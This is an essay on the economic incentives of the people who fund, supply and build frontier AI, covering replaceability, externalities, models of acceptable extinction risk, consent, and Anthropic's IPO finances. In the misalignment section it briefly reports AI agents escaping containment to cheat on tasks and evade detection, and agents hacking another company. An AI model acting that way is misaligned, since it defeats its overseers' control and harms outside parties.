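# Incentives of the people who build, fund and assist advanced AI

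## What advanced AI needs from people, and what counts as an incentive

A frontier model is an AI system about as capable as anyone can build at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models, and they need a lot of help. Investors put up money, factories make chips, researchers design experiments, and governments allow the work. Some of these people think the systems they help build could kill a great many people, or everyone. What each person gains or loses by helping affects how fast AI develops and which kinds of systems companies build.

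The work starts long before the training run that produces the finished model. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that AI systems produce) and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the money, chips and staff behind AI, estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on final training runs. After training, companies test the model, sell it and run it for users, which takes more chips.

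A developer is a company, laboratory or state project that trains advanced AI models, together with the people who direct it. A funder supplies capital to a developer. Funders include shareholders, lenders, donors and governments, as well as cloud and chip companies that invest in their own customers. A helper is anyone else whose work or consent an AI system needs, from employees and contractors to people who type questions into a chatbot. One firm can be both a funder and a helper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". An employee who receives shares as pay is still a helper, because she gave work for them rather than capital.

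| What AI needs | Who supplies it | What they get for it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Shareholders, lenders, cloud and chip companies, donors, governments | Shares, interest, a customer for their own products, influence |
| Chips | Chip designers and manufacturers, makers of memory and machinery, cloud companies that rent chips out | Sales and rent |
| Electricity | Power companies, and the towns that host data centres | Payment, tax revenue, some jobs |
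| Research | Scientists and engineers | Salary, shares, status, interesting problems |
| Training data and feedback | Writers, publishers, contractors, users | Licence fees, wages or use of the product; often nothing |
| Testing | Staff testers and outside evaluators | Wages, access to new models, a chance to catch a danger early |
| Customers | Businesses and individuals | Cheaper or better work |
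| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Economic growth, tax, military strength |

Anthropic now spends far more on compute (computing power) than on staff. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its staff cost $1.7 billion in the same quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Compute therefore cost nearly six times as much as staff. In 2025 the ratio was a little over two to one, according to a rougher estimate from Epoch AI.

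### Who could refuse, and would it matter?

A person's ability to stop the work depends on their replaceability, the probability that someone else would do the same thing if that person refused. You can't infer this from a large bill.

A single investor who declines to fund an AI company changes very little. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to the account of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An August 2026 case study of the company, which Epoch AI lists under *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Investors matter more as a group, because Anthropic's cash covers only about a seventh of the more than $895 billion it expects to spend in the coming years, a figure reported in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).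 The rest has to come from new capital or from customers.

Rubio-Licht notes that Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use and that much of its revenue comes without a long-term contract, so customers can leave quickly. But a customer who leaves over safety and still wants an AI system will go to a rival developer, so total spending on AI doesn't fall.

Chips are the hardest input to replace. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the specialised memory that goes into them. TSMC and the memory makers depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon. No rival could quickly replace ASML or TSMC. AI developers have more choice of cloud provider. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*,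 but Anthropic has spread its business across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, so it could survive losing one of them.

The United States government has run the one large trial of refusal in this market, broadly restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Within its own borders, a government's refusal is final, unlike a company's, because nobody else can grant the permission. Abroad, the refusal was only partly effective. The Chinese company Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain, and smugglers brought many Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips*, estimates that the computing power smuggled through the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard Nvidia chip). The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

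Electricity is more local. One AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak load. Opposition to new data centres is growing in the United States. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a developer has under contract from capacity that has power and permits. A town that refuses a data centre can delay the second kind, but the developer or its cloud partner can usually look for another town.

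Researchers fall somewhere in the middle. Going by Kabir's figures, Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and at those wages it could presumably refill most of the posts. A few people are much scarcer. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. No company offers that much to someone it could easily replace. A scientist who refuses after a discovery withholds much less than one who refuses before it, because most of the research budget goes on finding out what works. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. AI systems are also taking over part of the research, which makes any one scientist easier to do without.

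Any one writer contributes a tiny share of the training data, and developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data. The contractors who write and grade sample answers are also easy to replace, except where the work requires rare expertise. A developer can release a model without outside evaluators unless a law, a contract or its own policy requires their testing. If an evaluator refuses to take part, the developer may release the same model with one fewer check on it.

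### Misalignment, catastrophe and who pays

These incentives would be like those in any other industry if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. But AI systems can be misaligned, meaning that they pursue something different from what their developers or users intend. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, gives recent examples in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

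A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on an enormous scale, such as millions of deaths or humanity permanently losing control of its future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of such harm into malicious use, races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems that escape human control. The first three begin with people's actions, so incentives matter even to readers who find rogue AI far-fetched.

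Most of the harm would fall on people who had no say. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit of an act that falls on people who did not choose it. For example, a drug that an AI system discovers may benefit patients who never dealt with the developer. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives an example of a harmful externality. Someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The buyer believes that systems like this one are gradually taking power away from humanity, and does not want this to happen. But hiring the AI lawyer once adds very little to the danger and saves the buyer $9,900.

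### Incentives and motives

The client has an incentive to hire the AI lawyer, whether or not she does. An incentive is a consequence of an act that gives a particular person or organisation a reason to perform that act. Money is the obvious kind, but the respect of colleagues and the chance to work on a hard problem are incentives too. Incentives can conflict, and a person can have one without noticing it.

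A motive is what moves someone to act, and a justification is the reason they give, to other people or to themselves. Bengio has described how the two differed in his own case. For years he told himself that if catastrophic risks were real they were remote, and that other people would find the fixes in time. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He was presumably sincere the whole time, which makes such cases hard to spot, both for other people and for the person doing the reasoning.

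Selection affects which opinions are common among an AI company's staff. A company that builds frontier models will attract people who think building them is all right, and it will lose some who change their minds. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. Every such departure leaves the remaining staff a little more comfortable, on average, with what the company does, so they could come to agree almost completely even if money changed nobody's mind.

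Some researchers believe in the mission and also hold valuable shares, or soon will. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about AI risk. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he explained why he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He puts a double-digit probability on the kind of technology Anthropic builds destroying the entire future of the human species. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, but he joined anyway and decided to accept equity.

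The incentive is clear, and he acknowledges it. Employees who hold shares would lose money if the company chose safety over sales, and they might lose a lot if it dropped out of the race altogether. He would receive his shares only if he stayed long enough, which gives him another reason to stay. He chose not to turn the shares down partly because he could donate them, but someone who plans to give the money away still has reason to want the share price to rise.

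His motives are harder to determine. He wants the arrival of advanced AI to go well, and he says openly that he also gave weight to his own freedom and security, to helping his family and perhaps to having children. No outsider can measure how much each mattered in his decision. His justification is separate from his motives. He thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and that his own work there could be worth doing even if Anthropic doesn't. Whether he is right depends on evidence about Anthropic and about the work. His equity is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false.

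People's views also influence which AI company they join, though only loosely. Carlsmith felt better about joining Anthropic than he would have about joining some of its competitors, so someone with his views was more likely to end up there. But his impression was that he worried substantially more about misalignment than the typical person at the company.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much the equity matters. One wrote that a person who evaluates Claude should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that going further is unsafe. An Anthropic employee with equity replied that it barely affected their decisions, and that their social circle and a stable, high-status job were much stronger biases. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. That seems right, and it makes both the employee's belief that equity barely affects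 them and the critic's suspicion weak evidence of motive. Paying everyone in cash wouldn't solve the problem either because, as Carlsmith notes, people can be just as reluctant to risk a salary by causing trouble.

Outsiders can observe the terms people work under and what they do. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, so other considerations do sometimes outweigh money. It is much harder to tell how often this happens, since quiet decisions to stay for the shares don't make the news as resignations do.

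AI Impacts argues that knowing about an extinction risk is unlikely to reliably remove the economic reasons for deploying an AI system. The opposing view is that people would stop building a system that looked likely to kill them, and that nobody could finish it without them. Which view is right depends on whether the people whose help AI systems need have reason to withhold it when the risk is high, even though most of the harm would fall on others and someone else may be willing to take their place.

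## Why a person may gain from taking a risk that everyone shares

Writing for AI Impacts in 2022, Katja Grace argued that a person can care a great deal about humanity and still gain from deploying an AI system that might destroy it. Her four premises are that the person who builds or uses the system gets the benefit, that most of the loss falls on other people, that the loss is uncertain or far off, and that refusing may change little because somebody else would go ahead.

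Grace imagines an AI system that mines coal as aggressively as it can. It could make a mining company rich in the short run, and only later gain enough resources and control to mine destructively, harming the company's own people along with everyone else. The delay matters because people usually value a benefit to themselves now over a benefit to strangers later, and many say they don't care about humanity's survival for its own sake.

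Grace thought that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions behind it, but that assumption looks less safe now. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who writes about AI risk, notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that many experts expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) in under ten years. If they are right, most of the people building it will still be alive when it arrives. The argument can hold without the delay, but it then depends more on how much of the loss a person takes into account and how much difference refusing makes.

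### One career against a 1% chance

Grace describes a person who must either deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call off the project. This person believes that models above some unknown size will threaten humanity's survival, and puts the chance that this model is big enough at 1%. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career, which would suffer badly if they called off the project.

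A short formula makes the choice easier to examine. Let B be the person's private gain from going ahead, p the chance that the project causes a catastrophe, L the loss from a catastrophe as this person values it, and r their replaceability. If they go ahead, the chance of catastrophe is p. If they refuse, someone else does the same thing with probability r, so the chance is still pr. Refusing therefore removes only p − pr, and the person gains by proceeding if

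B > p(1 − r)L

Suppose B is one career and p is 0.01. If nobody else would take the person's place (r = 0), they have reason to stop only if L is more than 100 careers. If someone else probably would (r = 0.9), L must be more than 1,000 careers. For Grace's builder, L is far below both figures. By stopping, they would give up a career to avoid an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career.

Valuing everyone's survival, including that of the builder and the builder's family, at ten careers is less absurd than it may sound, given the figures that governments use. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out that US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. By that standard, Jones calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. For a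 builder who cares about four relatives as much as about themselves, avoiding that risk would be worth $500,000. Anthropic's average staff cost, about $107,000 per employee per month, adds up to more than that in under five months. If r is 0.9, it takes about two weeks.

This comparison is rough because the whole salary overstates B, which is the difference between this job and the next best one, and because well-paid people tend to value their lives at more than $10 million. Still, a decent person with ordinary attachments could pass the test at a 1% risk.

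The result depends heavily on replaceability, which is the number a builder can most easily get wrong. At r = 1 the right-hand side is zero, so any gain is enough, however likely or terrible the catastrophe. Elon Musk once warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his explanation from June 2025, when he said he had concluded that it was happening with or without him, "So you can either be a spectator or a participant." His reasoning assumes that r = 1, which is a very convenient belief for someone who wants to take part.

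The formula also treats a replacement as an exact copy of the person who refuses. If the replacement needs two years to catch up, a refusal delays the work by two years, but the formula leaves out the value of that delay. Refusing could also make things worse if the replacement would be more reckless, as many founders of AI companies say their rivals would be.

### Counting everyone's loss

The AI lawyer example shows how much smaller a client's own expected loss can be than the total for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred million such hires would together add ten percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. Each hire then adds one in a billion to that chance. For a client who values their own life at $10 million, that is an expected loss of one cent, against a saving of $9,900. But even if each of the world's roughly eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, a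 tenth of the American figure, the total expected loss from that single hire is $8 million.

The builder's choice also changes when the risk to everyone is counted. Using the official figure for the value of a life, a 1% risk of death costs each American $100,000, or $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. A project that brings the builder a few million dollars is well worth the risk to the builder, but it leaves the country far worse off unless it also brings other people enormous benefits.

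Acting together also changes r. Each of ten developers may correctly think that the other nine would carry on without it, and discount the danger by 90% or more. If all ten stop, nobody is left to replace them, so r falls to zero for the group. Each developer can therefore calculate correctly and decide to proceed, even though the combined result is one that none of them would have chosen alone.

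### If everyone dies, the developers die too

An obvious objection is that a developer whose AI kills everyone also dies, along with the developer's children, whereas the owner of a chemical plant can live upstream of its pollution. On this view, a rational and well-informed developer already has reason to avoid the catastrophe, and reckless development is a sign of ignorance about the danger.

The objection is right that self-preservation limits the risk people will take. L can't be smaller than the value a person puts on their own life, and few healthy, comfortable people would accept a 50% chance of death for any salary. If builders were sure that a particular system would kill them and that nobody else would build it, most would stop.

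A person who takes their own death into account still leaves out the deaths of everyone else who shares the risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy a very capable AI, where a failure causes each of them a loss of D. Each player takes its own loss fully into account, yet both deploy too early because their combined loss is 2D. Tan also argues that the race can cancel even a player's fear of its own ruin. The gap between one person's loss and the total loss is much wider when eight billion people share the risk.

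A better version of the objection is that benefits also spill over to other people, so the developer collects only part of their value. Private and common interests would match again if the developer's share of the benefits were as small as their share of the losses, but it is far larger. A chief executive who kept one thousandth of the benefits would have a share eight million times as large as one person's share of the deaths.

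Ignorance is also a problem, and it needs a different remedy. Testing and research can improve the estimate of p, but a developer with a perfect estimate may still choose to impose the risk on other people. A tax or a liability rule can make the developer count those people's losses, but it doesn't improve the estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, think that explanations from incentives are somewhat overdone. They put more weight on optimism about untried ideas, on a culture that has grown used to enormous risks, and on people who accept the danger in the abstract without feeling that it could happen to them. Their examples include Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who had every incentive to be careful but was killed by his own experimental engine in 1930.

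Valier's case shows that self-interest doesn't guarantee good judgement. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on incentives, since a person who gains from a low estimate of p has less reason to look for a higher one. Smaller harms don't raise the puzzle, because the developer doesn't have to share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made with an AI system without the victim's consent. These images harm the victim without raising the developer's costs. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

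### What risk would people accept if they shared the gains?

Some of the disagreement about AI would remain even if nobody could shift losses onto anyone else. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models that case. Everyone in the model gets the same economic growth and runs the same risk of extinction, so population size cancels out, and anything that is good for one person is good for everyone.

An imaginary planner decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by g = 10% and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors each consume c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today. The planner picks the T that gives the highest expected utility, with utility defined as

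u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes living better than death. The important number is γ, which controls how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never exceed ū, however much a person consumes.

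The planner keeps the AI running until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the starting value is about 6. If δ is 1%, the target is 10. With γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to reach the target, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and with γ = 3 the total risk is 2%. If δ is 2%, the target drops to 5, below the current US value, so the planner never turns the AI on. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

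His second version doesn't need them. He supposes that the AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone and asks how high that risk could be before the planner should refuse. He also assumes that a successful AI would halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
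| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. An average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units of utility, so infinite wealth would add only one more, and in the model ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway. Longer life isn't limited by this ceiling. A person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which are also what extinction would take away, so medical progress can justify risks that wealth can't.

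Growiec and Prettner (2025) also found, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that the acceptable risk depends mainly on this curvature. When γ is above 1, their planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grows. Jones finds his own results at γ = 1 unappealing when consumption is infinite, because the planner would then accept any risk short of certain death. His one-in-three figure is best quoted together with the 2% and 4% figures.

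Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI halves the death rate, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

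In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) commented on the one-in-three result: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" If he is right, a founder could be sincere, unselfish and fully informed, and still impose a risk that most people would reject. A founder with γ near 1 would see a 30% risk as a good bet for humanity, while customers with γ = 2 would want to stop at 5% unless they expected much longer lives. But richer people have more to lose and less to gain from extra consumption, so in the model they should be more cautious than the poor.

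Real gains from AI won't be equal. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that own no stake in AI and can't buy one to insure themselves against losing out. In one example, the good outcome is more than twice as likely as the bad one, and blocking AI would cost the household 1% of its consumption forever. The household still blocks it, even though the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers. The example shows that a gain for society gives people a reason to take the gamble only if compensation reaches them, or they at least expect it to. It doesn't show that most households would make the same choice, because it assumes a γ of 10, far above anything in Jones's table.

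### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make human extinction a subject of serious study, surprised many of his readers with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which argues for accepting quite large risks. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to an operation that might kill the patient. The disease will kill the patient anyway, and 170,000 people already die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and sets aside the future generations who would never be born if humanity died out.

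Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

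Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Waiting might be better than either, because safety research could lower the risk, though people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom writes m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If p₀ is the risk of launching today, and safety work shrinks it at a continuous rate s, the best time to wait is

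t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. When safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 5% means launching immediately. A risk of 20% calls for a wait of about eight months, and 50% for a little over nine years. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done. Very slow progress often shortens it too, because waiting buys so little.

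The best launch time in Bostrom's model can change sharply with the assumptions. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the simple model favours launching at once. If future years of life are discounted by 3% a year, it is best never to launch. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Bostrom's advice about when to pause is more robust. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to work with, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

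People also differ in how much they would gain. By the same arithmetic, if superintelligence would add 20 years to any life, someone with 10 years left gains on average if the risk is below 67%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. An elderly investor may therefore have a non-financial reason to hurry.

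The prospect of a cure for ageing is a weaker reason for any one engineer to build superintelligence than it seems, because the cure would also reach engineers who refused, provided that somebody built it. When r is high, one engineer's refusal barely changes the chance of the cure or the catastrophe, but it does mean giving up the salary and the shares. Bostrom's calculation bears more on what a government or a whole industry should do, though he says that even there it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

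Several readers on the forum LessWrong rejected the starting point of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that existing people care about their children's future and humanity's, so an account of their interests that leaves this out describes almost nobody. The same reader added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Another replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children and argue about politics almost entirely in terms of the living. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the narrow view of people's interests as a complete ethics, but that its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a better one.

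In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the probability of doom could instead stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. Under his simple model, it would then be worth killing 96% of people today so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call that monstrous. Yet average life expectancy is the same as with a 4% chance that everyone lives that long, so it must leave out whatever makes the killing monstrous.

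### Did anyone agree to this?

Häggström thinks part of the problem is that AI companies haven't asked for the consent of the people they put at risk. He imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström acknowledges that AI companies could bring far greater benefits than five minutes saved, but they are risking eight billion lives, and nobody knows the odds.

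Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called the risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below a half, and several companies are releasing models. He judges the present risk to be well into double digits, and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before deployment.

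In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He suggests the support of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because he accepts that an individual veto would stop almost any large engineering project and would have stopped past technological progress. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20% risk, or even 1%, in return for living to 1,000.

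The surgery comparison supports Häggström's objection. Even a surgeon who correctly believes that an operation would lengthen a patient's life has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the LessWrong discussion by saying that one can study what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of his paper, but it doesn't justify a company in using the paper as permission to take the risk.

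Consent is harder to apply to a delay. A dying patient who would gladly take Bostrom's gamble hasn't agreed to wait either, and a majority that votes to wait overrules that patient just as a company that launches overrules everyone else. Häggström's position also depends on the claim that imposing a new danger on people is worse than leaving them with an old one. Most people think something like that about taxi drivers and surgeons, but they may be less sure when the old danger is certain to kill them. A vote of the kind Häggström wants would be one way to find out.

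## Financial returns to owners, investors and suppliers

Most of the private gain that a developer's owners get from going ahead is a rise in the value of their shares. Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because US law required it to publish its accounts before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, in November 2026.

### Who gained from the share sale

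Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and each of them holds about 240 million shares. In October, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put each stake at $14 billion. At the offer price of $83 a share, each stake was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder $2 billion. They have promised to give most of the money away. Together they own 12.6% of the company (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic IPO*, 2026), but a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes.

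Private investors buy shares in companies that the public can't yet invest in, hoping to sell the shares for more later. In May, four investment firms led a $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). If Lichtenberg's October figure used the price from that round, investors in the round had gained about 40% on their investment, on paper, within six months.

Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion and a separate private sale brought in $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the $83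 offer price. People who bought at the offer price will profit only if they sell for more or the company pays dividends.

Anthropic also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the share price rises, the notes become more valuable, and the company records the increase as a loss. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment of this kind, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

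The operating figures are a better guide to the business. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly because of the notes. Operating expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

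### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon and Google will together own about 28% of Anthropic. Their combined stake is worth more than $300 billion at the IPO price, a paper gain of roughly $260 billion (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Each owns more of the company than its seven founders combined, but their shares generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

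Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic. The payments in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the dates and financing terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier provides in financing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $10 billion for shares in 2026, and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions |
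| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | $5 billion for shares in 2026, up to $15 billion more as computing capacity grows, and $6.2 billion in older interest-free loans |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | An investment in shares |
| Broadcom | Rent on equipment | A credit line that Anthropic can use to pay the rent |

Critics often call such deals circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as revenue, and that's partly true here. But even if Anthropic drew all $50 billion of the 2026 financing from Google and Amazon, the money would cover only about a fifth of the minimum it owes them, so customers or other investors have to provide the rest.

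The financing terms make it easier for Anthropic to raise money if it grows quickly. Google's extra money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Amazon's arrives in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Zinner notes that Anthropic has met the revenue targets so far.

Google has mixed incentives because it owns part of Anthropic and also develops its own frontier models. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons, Google would lose as a shareholder but might win some of the customers. It therefore has less reason than an ordinary Anthropic shareholder to rush Anthropic, and more reason to want the whole market to grow.

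OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which is both a shareholder and its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI's total revenue.

The largest technology companies are building data centres because they expect such demand to last. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together, this is roughly half a trillion dollars, although some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Once a company has paid for a data centre, it needs customers to use it, whether or not it thinks those customers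 should slow their AI development.

### Why slower growth is expensive

Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 billion next year and signs a contract to pay $60 billion for compute, regardless of its revenue. If revenue meets expectations, it has $40 billion left for other expenses and profit. If revenue is 30% lower, at $70 billion, it has $10 billion left, a drop of 75%. If it had instead rented chips as needed, at 60 cents for each dollar of revenue, the same shortfall would have left it with $28 billion.

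Fixed costs take up a smaller share of a developer's revenue as sales grow. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about double its revenue in the first half of 2025. Zinner reports that they had fallen to 55% of revenue by the first half of 2026, largely because sales had grown faster than the cost of capacity booked in advance.

Developers also have a good reason to sign long contracts. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compute costs Anthropic much more when rented at short notice. The company spent $5 billion on such rentals in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending for the period.

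Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on compute, and $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press. At the third quarter's pace, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion, which wouldn't quite cover those payments, even before staff pay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added more, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it can't stay at its present size for long. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

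Anthropic may end up paying less or more than the $895 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of it, is conditional or can be cancelled. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once short initial periods end in January and March 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion for compute that it left out of the total.

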